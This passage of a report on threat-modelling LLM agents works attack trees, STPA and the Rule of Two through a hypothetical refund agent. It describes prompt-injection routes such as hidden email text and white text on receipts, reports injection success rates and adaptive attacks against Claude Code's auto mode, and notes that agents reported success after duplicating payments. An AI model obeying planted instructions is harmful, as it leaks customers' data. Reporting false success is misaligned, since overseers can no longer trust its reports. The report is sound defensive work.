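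None of the controls lowers the likelihood that hidden instructions steer the agent. Van hamme and colleagues rate that likelihood as high throughout, because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job. The controls help only by limiting what a successful injection can do.

Read-only access cuts the score from 6 to 3, but the score doesn't reflect that the agent can no longer cancel any bookings, including the ones the developer wanted to cancel. The paper also lists a milder control, in which a person confirms each change before the database saves it. The refund office would need a similar control, since a read-only agent can't pay refunds.

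These scores are expert judgements about a realistic but invented deployment, and they don't measure how often attacks succeed. They are better evidence of which routes a control closes than of how much safer the agent becomes. Anyone can check the closed routes against the design.

### A healthcare assistant on partial knowledge

OpenClaw already existed, so the analysts could read its documentation and default settings. A team at the design stage has less information. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) designed the method in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* for that stage and demonstrated it on a model of a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and calls outside services such as translators. The analysis covers three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaked health records and loss of access to the service.

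The method uses attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with controls attached to the steps they make harder. Every path is an ordered AND, meaning that the preconditions must be met before the attack can be executed. For prompt injection, the precondition is that the attacker gains some control over what reaches the model, and the execution is the injection itself. This structure distinguishes between controls that keep attackers from reaching the model and controls that make the model harder to exploit once they reach it.

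With no system to test, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow likelihoods from known flaws in other software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard way to rate such flaws, and public databases hold ratings for many of them. For each step in a tree, the analyst finds a comparable flaw and copies the part of its rating that describes how easy it is to exploit. The formula is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

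where the four factors stand for how close the attacker has to be (attack vector), how difficult the conditions are (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (user interaction). An attack over a network with simple conditions, no prior access and no help from a user gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum.

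The scores combine much as they do in MATRA. An OR node takes the highest score below it, and both kinds of AND node take the lowest. The analyst adds the severity of the harm only at the top of the tree, so a step that appears in several trees keeps the same score in each.

In the prompt injection path, for example, the attacker has five possible ways in, with scores from 2.07 for a stolen access key to 3.89 for a user's hijacked computer, so the preconditions score 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, and so does the path. Adding 3.60 for the severity of interfering with treatment and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as high.

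Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare sets of controls. They rate each control's cost from 1 (a small configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Controls added | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Sessions tied to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Controls on all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
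| Cleaning and separating the text that reaches the model | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Controls on all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to known devices protects against the hijacked computer, but the attacker can use the next easiest way in, as with Schneier's bribe. Controls on the incoming text achieve more and can cost less. The best place to spend money varies between paths. When the attacker tampers with the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controls on execution alone lower the path's score to 1.62, as low as any combination in the comparison.

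Human approval is the most expensive control in the table, and adding it to the five others doesn't change the path score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it helps teams avoid "double-paying" for controls, though they still see a case for approval as a safeguard for high-impact actions. Their caution is justified, because an attacker who has to get past two barriers succeeds less often than one who faces only the harder barrier, unless everyone who beats the first also beats the second. A rule that takes the lowest score doesn't reflect that difference, so an office shouldn't use it alone to decide that a second barrier is unnecessary.

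The method can also make a system look safer when an analyst thinks of an extra, harder way in, even though the easy way is still open. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate execution as difficult if at least half of the ways in are difficult. In one of their small examples, which has one easy and one difficult way in, the path scores 2.1. With only the easy way in, the same formulas would give 2.8.

Thirteen of the fifteen branches across the three trees also get the same score, 7.5, before any controls, partly because most begin with an easy attack over a network. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the totals matter less than how far they fall when a team adds controls, and that the trees show where paths with equal scores differ. That is a fair defence of using the scores to compare controls, but it also means that the initial scores give a team little help in deciding which path to deal with first.

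Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that cleaning and separating text makes injection considerably harder, whereas Van hamme and colleagues expect injection to succeed despite such filters. The second assumption is safer for a harm that the office can't reverse, such as leaked bank details.

### A tree for the refund agent

The refund team can now build a tree from three of its own risks: hidden instructions (R1), access to every record (R2) and replies to any address (R3).

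Harm: a stranger receives other customers' bank details (ordered AND)

1. The agent follows a hidden instruction, R1 (OR)
   - in the text of an email
   - in white text on a scanned receipt
2. The agent looks up customers who have nothing to do with the case, R2
3. The agent sends their details to the attacker, R3 (OR)
   - to an address given in the hidden instruction
   - to the attacker's own address on file, if the attacker is also a customer

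The last route is new. The team had planned to send replies only to the address on the customer's record, which stops an outsider but not a dishonest customer.

In an ordered AND, the team has to rate each step as if the earlier ones have already happened, so it can't reuse the likelihoods of 5, 2 and 4 from the earlier table. Doing so would mean multiplying the lowest, 2, by an impact of 4 for a leak of many records, which wrongly scores the tree at 8, the same as R2 on its own. The second step should be rated 5, because once a hidden instruction is steering the agent, nothing prevents the lookup tool from returning any record the agent asks for.

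| Design | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest | Score (× 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods copied from the list | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Each step rated after the one before | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| With a filter for hidden instructions | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| With replies only to the address on file | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| With lookups limited to the sender's record | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

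The ratings are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The office's rule is to treat any risk that scores 12 or more. It could have accepted each of the three risks alone under that rule, but it must treat the combined risk. The filter doesn't change the combined score, and the rule about replies leaves it at 12, which still requires treatment. The best option is to limit the lookup. The harness would pass the sender's address to the lookup tool, which would return only that customer's record, whatever request the model generated. A thief who forged a customer's address could still obtain that person's details, so R3 would still need attention, but a single email could no longer expose every customer's details.

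### When several moderate paths add up

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. For example, if an objective has four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success in a year, the rule takes the highest chance, 30%, which is "possible" in the UK government's toolkit. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which is "likely". If the scenario also requires a second, independent objective with a 90% chance, the rule still gives 30% for the whole scenario, while the actual chance is about 68%.

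Taking the lowest value for steps that must all succeed has the opposite effect. Two unrelated steps with a 50% chance each will both succeed 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the limits for two fallible checks. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, they fail together 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time, when the weaker check also makes every error the better one makes. The lowest value is therefore the worst case for an AND node, and the highest value is the best case for an OR node.

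So a single score from this rule can be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. A tree with many routes and few steps tends to score too low, and agents often have such trees because they read many kinds of input. Van hamme and colleagues partly address the problem by recommending a second view of the same tree, which covers all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one. In the OpenClaw case, that view would show that the sandbox closes a route, even though the score stays at 9. Van hamme and colleagues leave a formal way of combining uncertain paths to future work. Until there is one, a team could raise the likelihood by one level whenever three or more separate routes share the top rating.

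### Checks that fail together

The arithmetic so far depends on the routes being unrelated. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes failures that share a cause and can defeat the purpose of having backups. The nuclear industry has studied them since the 1970s, because a reactor with three pumps is little safer than one with a single pump if the same flood disables all three.

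Suppose the refund office runs three checks for hidden instructions, and each misses 10% of them. An attack succeeds only if all three checks miss it. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks, or 10 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause. All three checks might, for example, read text that the same program extracts from attachments, while the agent looks at the image itself. Anything the program fails to extract then gets past all three. The common cause makes all three checks fail in 0.1 × 10% = 1% of attacks. Each check also misses about 9% of attacks for reasons of its own, and all three do so together in 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of attacks. In total, all three checks miss about 1.07% of attacks, or 107 in 10,000, roughly eleven times the first estimate.

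Adding a fourth check of the same kind would hardly help. If the checks missed independently, it would cut the rate at which all of them miss from 0.1% to 0.01%, but with the common cause the rate would fall only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Having one of the checks look at the image directly would help the office far more.

Common causes have the reverse effect on an OR node. If the four 30% routes above all depend on the same weakness, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works is much closer to 30% than to 76%. The team therefore needs to know what the branches share before combining their likelihoods.

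Several studies have found that LLM-based checks share many errors, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and some items were ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

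Using models from different families may not solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. Errors were less correlated in mixed pairs than in pairs from one family (0.26 against 0.36), but mixed pairs accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. If two checks each missed 10% of cases, those correlations would lead both to miss the same case about 3.3% of the time for a mixed pair and 4.2% for a pair from one family, far more than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

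Testing checks in pairs isn't enough either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. In a test of 67 models, every model failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The result rests on just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the office should count how often all three checks miss the same attack.

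These experiments concern sentences, factual claims and mathematics, so they can't give the right figure for hidden instructions in refund emails. They do show that it is a poor default to assume checks fail independently. A check that reads text is best paired with one that doesn't, such as the limit on lookups, because the wording of an email can't change that limit.

### What the analyst leaves out

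An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Schneier accepts that an analyst may forget an attack and suggests passing the tree to someone else to add to, possibly over several months. Shostack is more critical and writes that attack trees are very hard to create, "despite their surface appeal". His example is a thief who pours liquid nitrogen on a safe and hits it with a hammer. Someone who asks how to open the safe without the combination may never think of that, and the tree doesn't show how many branches are missing. He also warns that trees turn up many problems the team cannot fix.

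Van hamme and colleagues agree that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues behind it, but they argue that a tree makes gaps easier to repair. When researchers publish a new injection technique, the team can add it under the right objective and see at once which harms it affects. This is an advantage over a flat list, but it works less well if an entire harm is missing from the top of a tree, because the team then has no place to attach the new technique.

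*Threat Modelling*, the UK Government Digital Service's guidance for its own teams, recommends holding attack tree workshops, ideally in the design phase, and inviting people such as user researchers and product managers as well as developers and security staff. A caseworker at the refund office, for example, would know that some customers share an email address with a relative, which affects any rule based on the sender's address. But a workshop is better for collecting threats than for arranging them. Shostack describes a team that studied attacks on elections and failed to sort its threats into a tree as a group, so individual members did it instead. He also advises teams to mark a blocked route on the tree instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that someone considered it.

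Software can suggest routes too. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system of several LLM agents that drafts attack trees at the design stage, matches the steps to known attack techniques and proposes mitigations. Nagaraja and Bahsi also expect LLMs to help by suggesting missing preconditions, but only in an advisory role, with a person checking their output. Models often make the same mistakes, so if a second model also finds no gaps in a tree, that adds little evidence that the tree is complete.

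Another weakness is that the tree needs a likelihood for each basic threat at the bottom, and a new agent has no record to supply one. *Security Risk Assessment with Attack Trees* (Jakšić, Herzner and Siddhartha, 2020) gives guidance for systems still to be developed, yet it says these likelihoods should be known. Van hamme and colleagues rely on expert judgement for now and suggest that data from simulated attacks or operational logs could improve the ratings. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes how to get such data by splitting a harm into a chain of required steps, each a single call to the model that a team can test separately. The refund team could do this before building anything else, by giving a candidate model a system prompt, a forged receipt and a made-up list of tools, and counting how often it requests the wrong record.

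Van hamme and colleagues have tried MATRA only on a single agent and say it may need extending for systems in which agents message one another. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case with attack graphs, which software generates from facts about the system and rules about which steps enable others. Its case studies include attacks that spread across connected agents. The refund office has only one agent and three steps to consider, so it can trace the path on paper without such software.

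The paper leaves readers to choose which harms to analyse. MATRA includes accidents, and the cancelled bookings show that a tree can handle them, but only if somebody puts an accident at the top. For example, a tree that starts with stolen bank details does not cover an agent that pays doubtful claims because the office judges it on speed.

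## Analysing who controls what, including failures without an attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harms that can happen without an attacker or a faulty part, such as paying doubtful claims to save time. The analyst works out who or what controls each part of a system, what information each controller acts on, and when an ordinary command would do harm.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

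The theory comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) applies systems thinking to safety. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates it with a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a moving ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The cars, devices and ferries had all worked as designed.

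The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was similar. Sensors on its legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

Older safety methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) also distinguishes safety and security from reliability. A refund agent that answers every email and never crashes is reliable, but it can still pay the wrong people.

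*An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) describes STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA with the same early steps. The analyst considers deliberate attacks only at the last step, when explaining why a harmful command might occur. Young and Leveson reason that defenders have little control over attackers but a good deal over the weaknesses in their own system.

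### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how they could come about.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The refund office might start with three of each:

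| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| L1: the office loses public money | H1: the office sends a payment that no valid, unpaid claim supports |
| L2: a customer goes without money the office owes them | H2: a valid claim stays unpaid past its deadline |
| L3: a stranger learns someone's private details | H3: a message to one person contains another person's details |

The analysis concentrates on hazards because the office can control whether it sends a wrong payment, but not whether the recipient gives the money back. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes "the office must pay only when a valid, unpaid claim supports the payment". If the office sends a wrong payment anyway, a second constraint requires someone to notice it in time to recall the money.

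The control structure shows who has authority over what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The data flow diagram shows the same office, but it doesn't show which parts give commands or what information they have when they give them.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Targets, limits and instructions | Number of cases closed, complaints |
| Approver | Approve or reject refunds above £200 | The agent's summary |
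| Agent | Pay refund, send reply, write note | Emails, customer records, results from tools |
| Payment system | Transfer money | The bank's confirmation |

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing this structure can expose flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. Here the managers can see how fast the agent closes cases but not how often it pays claims it should have refused. They won't learn this from complaints, because people who receive money they aren't entitled to rarely complain. Even at this early stage, the analysis yields a requirement that a clerk recheck a random sample of paid claims each week and that the managers see the error rate beside the speed figures.

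Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. The agent has beliefs about whether a claim is valid and whether the office has already paid it. Many accidents start when such a belief is wrong.

### One command, four ways to go wrong

In the third step, the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "pay refund", the results might be these:

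| How the command is unsafe | At the refund office | Hazard | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent closes a valid claim without paying it | H2 | The harness must not close a claim as paid without a reference number from the payment system |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays more than the office owes, or pays into a stranger's account | H1 | The payment tool must take the account from the customer's record and reject any amount above what the customer originally paid |
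| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays again before it knows what happened to its first payment on the same claim | H1 | The payment tool must make sure that repeated requests for one refund produce only one payment |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single payment. With instalments, the agent could stop early or carry on after the last one | H1, H2 | If the office introduces instalments, the payment system must fix their number and total at the start |

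The last type applies only to commands that continue over time, so it does not apply to a single payment. Leveson and Thomas advise teams to check every entry they mark as not applicable. The office should keep this entry on file, since a later decision to offer instalments would make it relevant.

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because paying refunds is usually safe. It must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. For example, an entry could read "the agent pays a claim that the office has already paid". "The agent pays because it thinks the claim is unpaid" explains the error, so it belongs in the fourth step.

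Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. Their claim applies to the types of error, but the team still has to think of the contexts.

### Paying twice

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe command could occur, or how a safe one could fail to have its proper effect. The entry on timing has an explanation that needs no attacker. Suppose the office owes a customer £150:

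1. The agent calls the payment tool, which passes the request to the payment system.
2. The payment system is busy and puts the request in a queue. The tool receives no answer within 30 seconds and returns a timeout.
3. The agent checks the customer's payment history, which doesn't show a refund yet.
4. The agent concludes that the payment failed and requests it again.
5. The payment system processes both requests, and the customer receives £300.

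Each payment is under £200, so nobody asks for approval, although a single refund of £300 would have needed it. The tool enforced its limit, the payment system made the payments it was instructed to make, and the agent checked before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) identifies this as a distinct kind of failure, in which the agent's beliefs no longer match reality even though the agent and the tool are each correct.

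*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action in this way, using 25,930 test runs on six simulated services, including billing and email. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first, but they repeated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way. Across the whole experiment, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so the refund office couldn't rely on its agent to report the mistake.

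Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. After a timeout, an agent can't distinguish a request that will never arrive from one that is slow. An agent that eventually tries again in the first case will also try again in the second, if the delay is long enough. Waiting before the check helps if the office knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes led to the right result in 99% of runs. With delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

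Out-of-date feedback can also do harm. Excluding actions that were safe to repeat, the strongest models repeated 28% of actions when they could check a service's records, but only 13% when they could not, because they then usually asked a person instead. An empty payment history just after a timeout should therefore count as "unknown", not "unpaid".

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request. The payment system carries out only one request per label, however many times it receives that label. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Retries that reused the original key while the first request was still on its way never produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

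The refund office can turn this into three requirements:

- The payment tool, and not the model, must create one key for each refund and reuse it on every attempt.
- The £200 threshold must apply to the total requested on a claim, including requests that have had no answer.
- If the payment system doesn't accept keys, the tool must block a second attempt after a timeout and pass the case to a clerk.

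The office should find out early whether its payment system accepts keys, because the 56% figure is an average over services, most of which didn't accept them. Where a service did, the strongest models repeated only 1.5% of actions across all faults where the action had gone through.

For STPA-Sec, the team then considers how someone could cause the same error deliberately. A customer could write, "My refund never arrived, please send it again". If the agent accepts this as true, it reaches the same false conclusion as after the timeout. A key based on the claim number blocks the second payment in both cases. The earlier list of threats included someone splitting a large claim into small payments (R4), and the threshold on the total also deals with that.

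### STPA applied to LLM agents

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies recommended STPA and STPA-Sec for agents, including systems that have only been proposed. They think analysing components separately is not enough, because security risks in agents often come from interactions. So far, few applications have been published, and they are mostly exploratory.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague, even though nobody attacked the agent and each tool worked as intended.

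Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by listing what each affected person values, treating the opposite of each value as a loss and deriving requirements from those losses. They then made the requirements precise enough for software to enforce. One rule keeps event details out of emails to people who weren't invited, unless the user agrees. Another makes the agent notify every attendee after a change. They checked these rules in a formal model, using software that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The comparison didn't involve a working agent.

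Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a much larger system, a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed it from public documents and applied STPA with two related methods. They found that a valid command can come too late to help, and raised the question of a 30-minute monitoring delay when the agent acts much faster than that. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome when AI is faster than the people controlling it. At the refund office, an agent that pays one claim a minute would make thirty payments before anyone acted on a half-hourly alert, so the power to stop payments is of limited use without a deadline for using it.

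Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with matching power to reduce it. Tests of the model itself wouldn't reveal this gap, and the researchers present their analysis as a complement to such tests.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) covers another kind of control, which data scientists exercise when they modify LLMs that call other software. In the refund office, whoever edits the system prompt or replaces the model is also a controller, and could make the change at the wrong moment, such as halfway through a batch of claims.

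Neither Doshi and colleagues nor Carlucci and colleagues compared STPA with a threat catalogue or an attack tree on the same agent. Leveson and Thomas report that in evaluations STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. However, Leveson developed STPA, and those evaluations were not of LLM agents. The better reason to use STPA here is that it leads a team to problems like the double payment, which a search for attackers could easily miss.

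### Cost, ranking and opaque models

STPA takes time and practice. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) says the search for unsafe control actions depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) says the amount of material can grow exponentially. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor.

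A team can reduce the work by starting small, with as little as one controller, one command and one thing to control. The refund office has five main commands: the agent's payments, replies and notes, the approver's decisions and the managers' targets. Checking each command for four types of error makes 20 questions, compared with 49 for STRIDE, although each of the 20 takes longer to answer. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a fixed format for the last step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck.

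LLMs can also help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they worked through the checklist of errors effectively. A tool that misses hazards is itself a safety problem, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM-assisted STPA tool. A person who knows the office should check the output of any such tool.

Another objection is that STPA doesn't rank its findings. It deliberately considers the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how likely each problem is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes to Leveson the view that probability is unknowable. Leveson and Thomas reply that every finding leads back to a loss, so a team that ranks its losses has also ranked its findings. This works for severity, but two findings that lead to the same loss remain tied, even if one would happen weekly and the other once in ten years. Berger, in *STPA Guide*, connects the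 method with the Risk Priority Number, which normally multiplies ranks for severity, frequency and ease of detection. Using that number would bring back the weaknesses Cox found in risk matrices. For the double payment, the refund office can more simply count how often its present payment system times out.

The most serious objection for agents is that engineers can't inspect an LLM's process model as they can a conventional controller's, where the code shows which signal makes it register that an aircraft has landed. Small changes in wording can also alter what an LLM does. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave a model called GPT-5.6 Luna a valid idempotency key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models reused the valid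 key every time, and no one could have predicted that difference from a specification.

Defenders of STPA can point out that it has always covered people, whose beliefs analysts can't read either. The team examines what information reaches a controller and what would happen if the controller drew the wrong conclusion. It can then place the constraint outside the model, as Doshi and colleagues recommend. If the payment tool sets the key, the model's reaction to a label no longer matters. A second LLM would be a poor substitute for this constraint because, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), LLMs are too unpredictable to enforce security rules.

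This reply is convincing for amounts, accounts and repeated payments, which ordinary code can check, but weaker for decisions that depend on judgement. No payment tool can verify that a scanned receipt is genuine, so the office has to limit the loss from a wrong answer or have a person decide.

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, and *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a detailed analysis makes it easier to assume a system is safe because it passed. The refund office's own control structure, for example, has a gap. If a clerk can still pay refunds over the phone, the clerk and the agent control the same money, and a key created by the agent's payment tool won't stop them from both paying the same claim.

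## Ruling out risky combinations of capabilities

Threat lists, attack trees and control structures depend on an analyst thinking of the right threat, route or context. A team can rely less on the analyst's foresight by looking only at what the agent will be able to do. Some capabilities are dangerous together whatever form an attack takes, so the team refuses to build an agent that has all of them. The team can apply this test without estimating likelihoods or assigning scores.

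### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known version comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

If an agent has all three capabilities, an attacker can tell it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the theft fails. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code. The connector could read comments that anyone can post, read private projects, and publish proposed changes that exposed what it had read.

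The third capability is easy to underestimate, since anything that loads a web address can send data out. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2026) includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, so data could leak when the user opened an email. To remove the capability, a team has to block every route by which data can leave, which is why the sandbox that Van hamme and colleagues tested did not lower the risk by itself.

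Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

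Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a database or a bank balance. A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two covers other harms too. Willison acknowledges this limitation of the trifecta in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) and welcomes the wider rule. If a hidden instruction makes the refund agent pay a false claim, the trifecta doesn't apply because no private data leaves the office. The Rule of Two does apply, because the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state. Willison thinks removing one of the trifecta's three capabilities is the only reliable way to prevent data theft, while Meta accepts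 all three capabilities in its own rule if the agent is supervised.

### Deciding before there is anything to test

Both rules suit the design stage because the proposal already shows which capabilities the agent will have. People who would score a likelihood differently will rarely disagree about whether the agent reads email from the public, and a newly discovered attack doesn't change that answer. At this stage, the team can also still drop a tool or divide the work between two agents.

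A team that assembles its own agent has another reason to decide early. Willison notes that vendors fixed most of the data leaks researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the route the data took. Vendors can't do that for tools that a customer combined. The refund office is choosing its own five tools, so it has to find the dangerous combinations itself.

### How often injections succeed

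The case for these rules assumes that defenders can make prompt injection rarer but can't eliminate it. Test results from 2026 show large improvements, and some challenge that assumption.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the strongest result. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each of the coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or leaked data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automatic review.

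*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports less reassuring figures. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones it had found in real products. The attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a third test, by the security firm Gray Swan, which measured success after 15 attempts.

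| Test | Model and set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol without automatic review | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
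| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% each |
| PromptArmor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |

Claude Opus 5 resists almost every attack in one test but fails one time in ten in another, so the failure rate depends heavily on the attacks and the setting. The tests' sponsors also have opposite interests, since Anthropic sells the model and PromptArmor sells protection.

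The zero may understate the risk, because the attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker would tune them against the one in use. Willison describes an experiment from October 2025 in which researchers tried 12 published defences against attacks that could adapt. Attackers' success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with adaptive attacks, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, adds that Rehberger's success rate of 60% to 80% rests on sets of only five runs. These are too few to estimate the rate, but they show that it is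 not zero.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reported figures for an agent that ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

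Even the lowest success rate for injections in PromptArmor's test would be too high for the refund office. If 50 hidden instructions arrived in a year and each had an independent 2.4% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The premise therefore holds, although the best models have made successful injections much less common.

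### The refund agent's forbidden set

The team can now check each of the agent's five tools against Meta's three properties.

| Tool | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive access | C: changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes, anyone can write | Yes, other people's messages | No |
| Look up a record | No | Yes | No |
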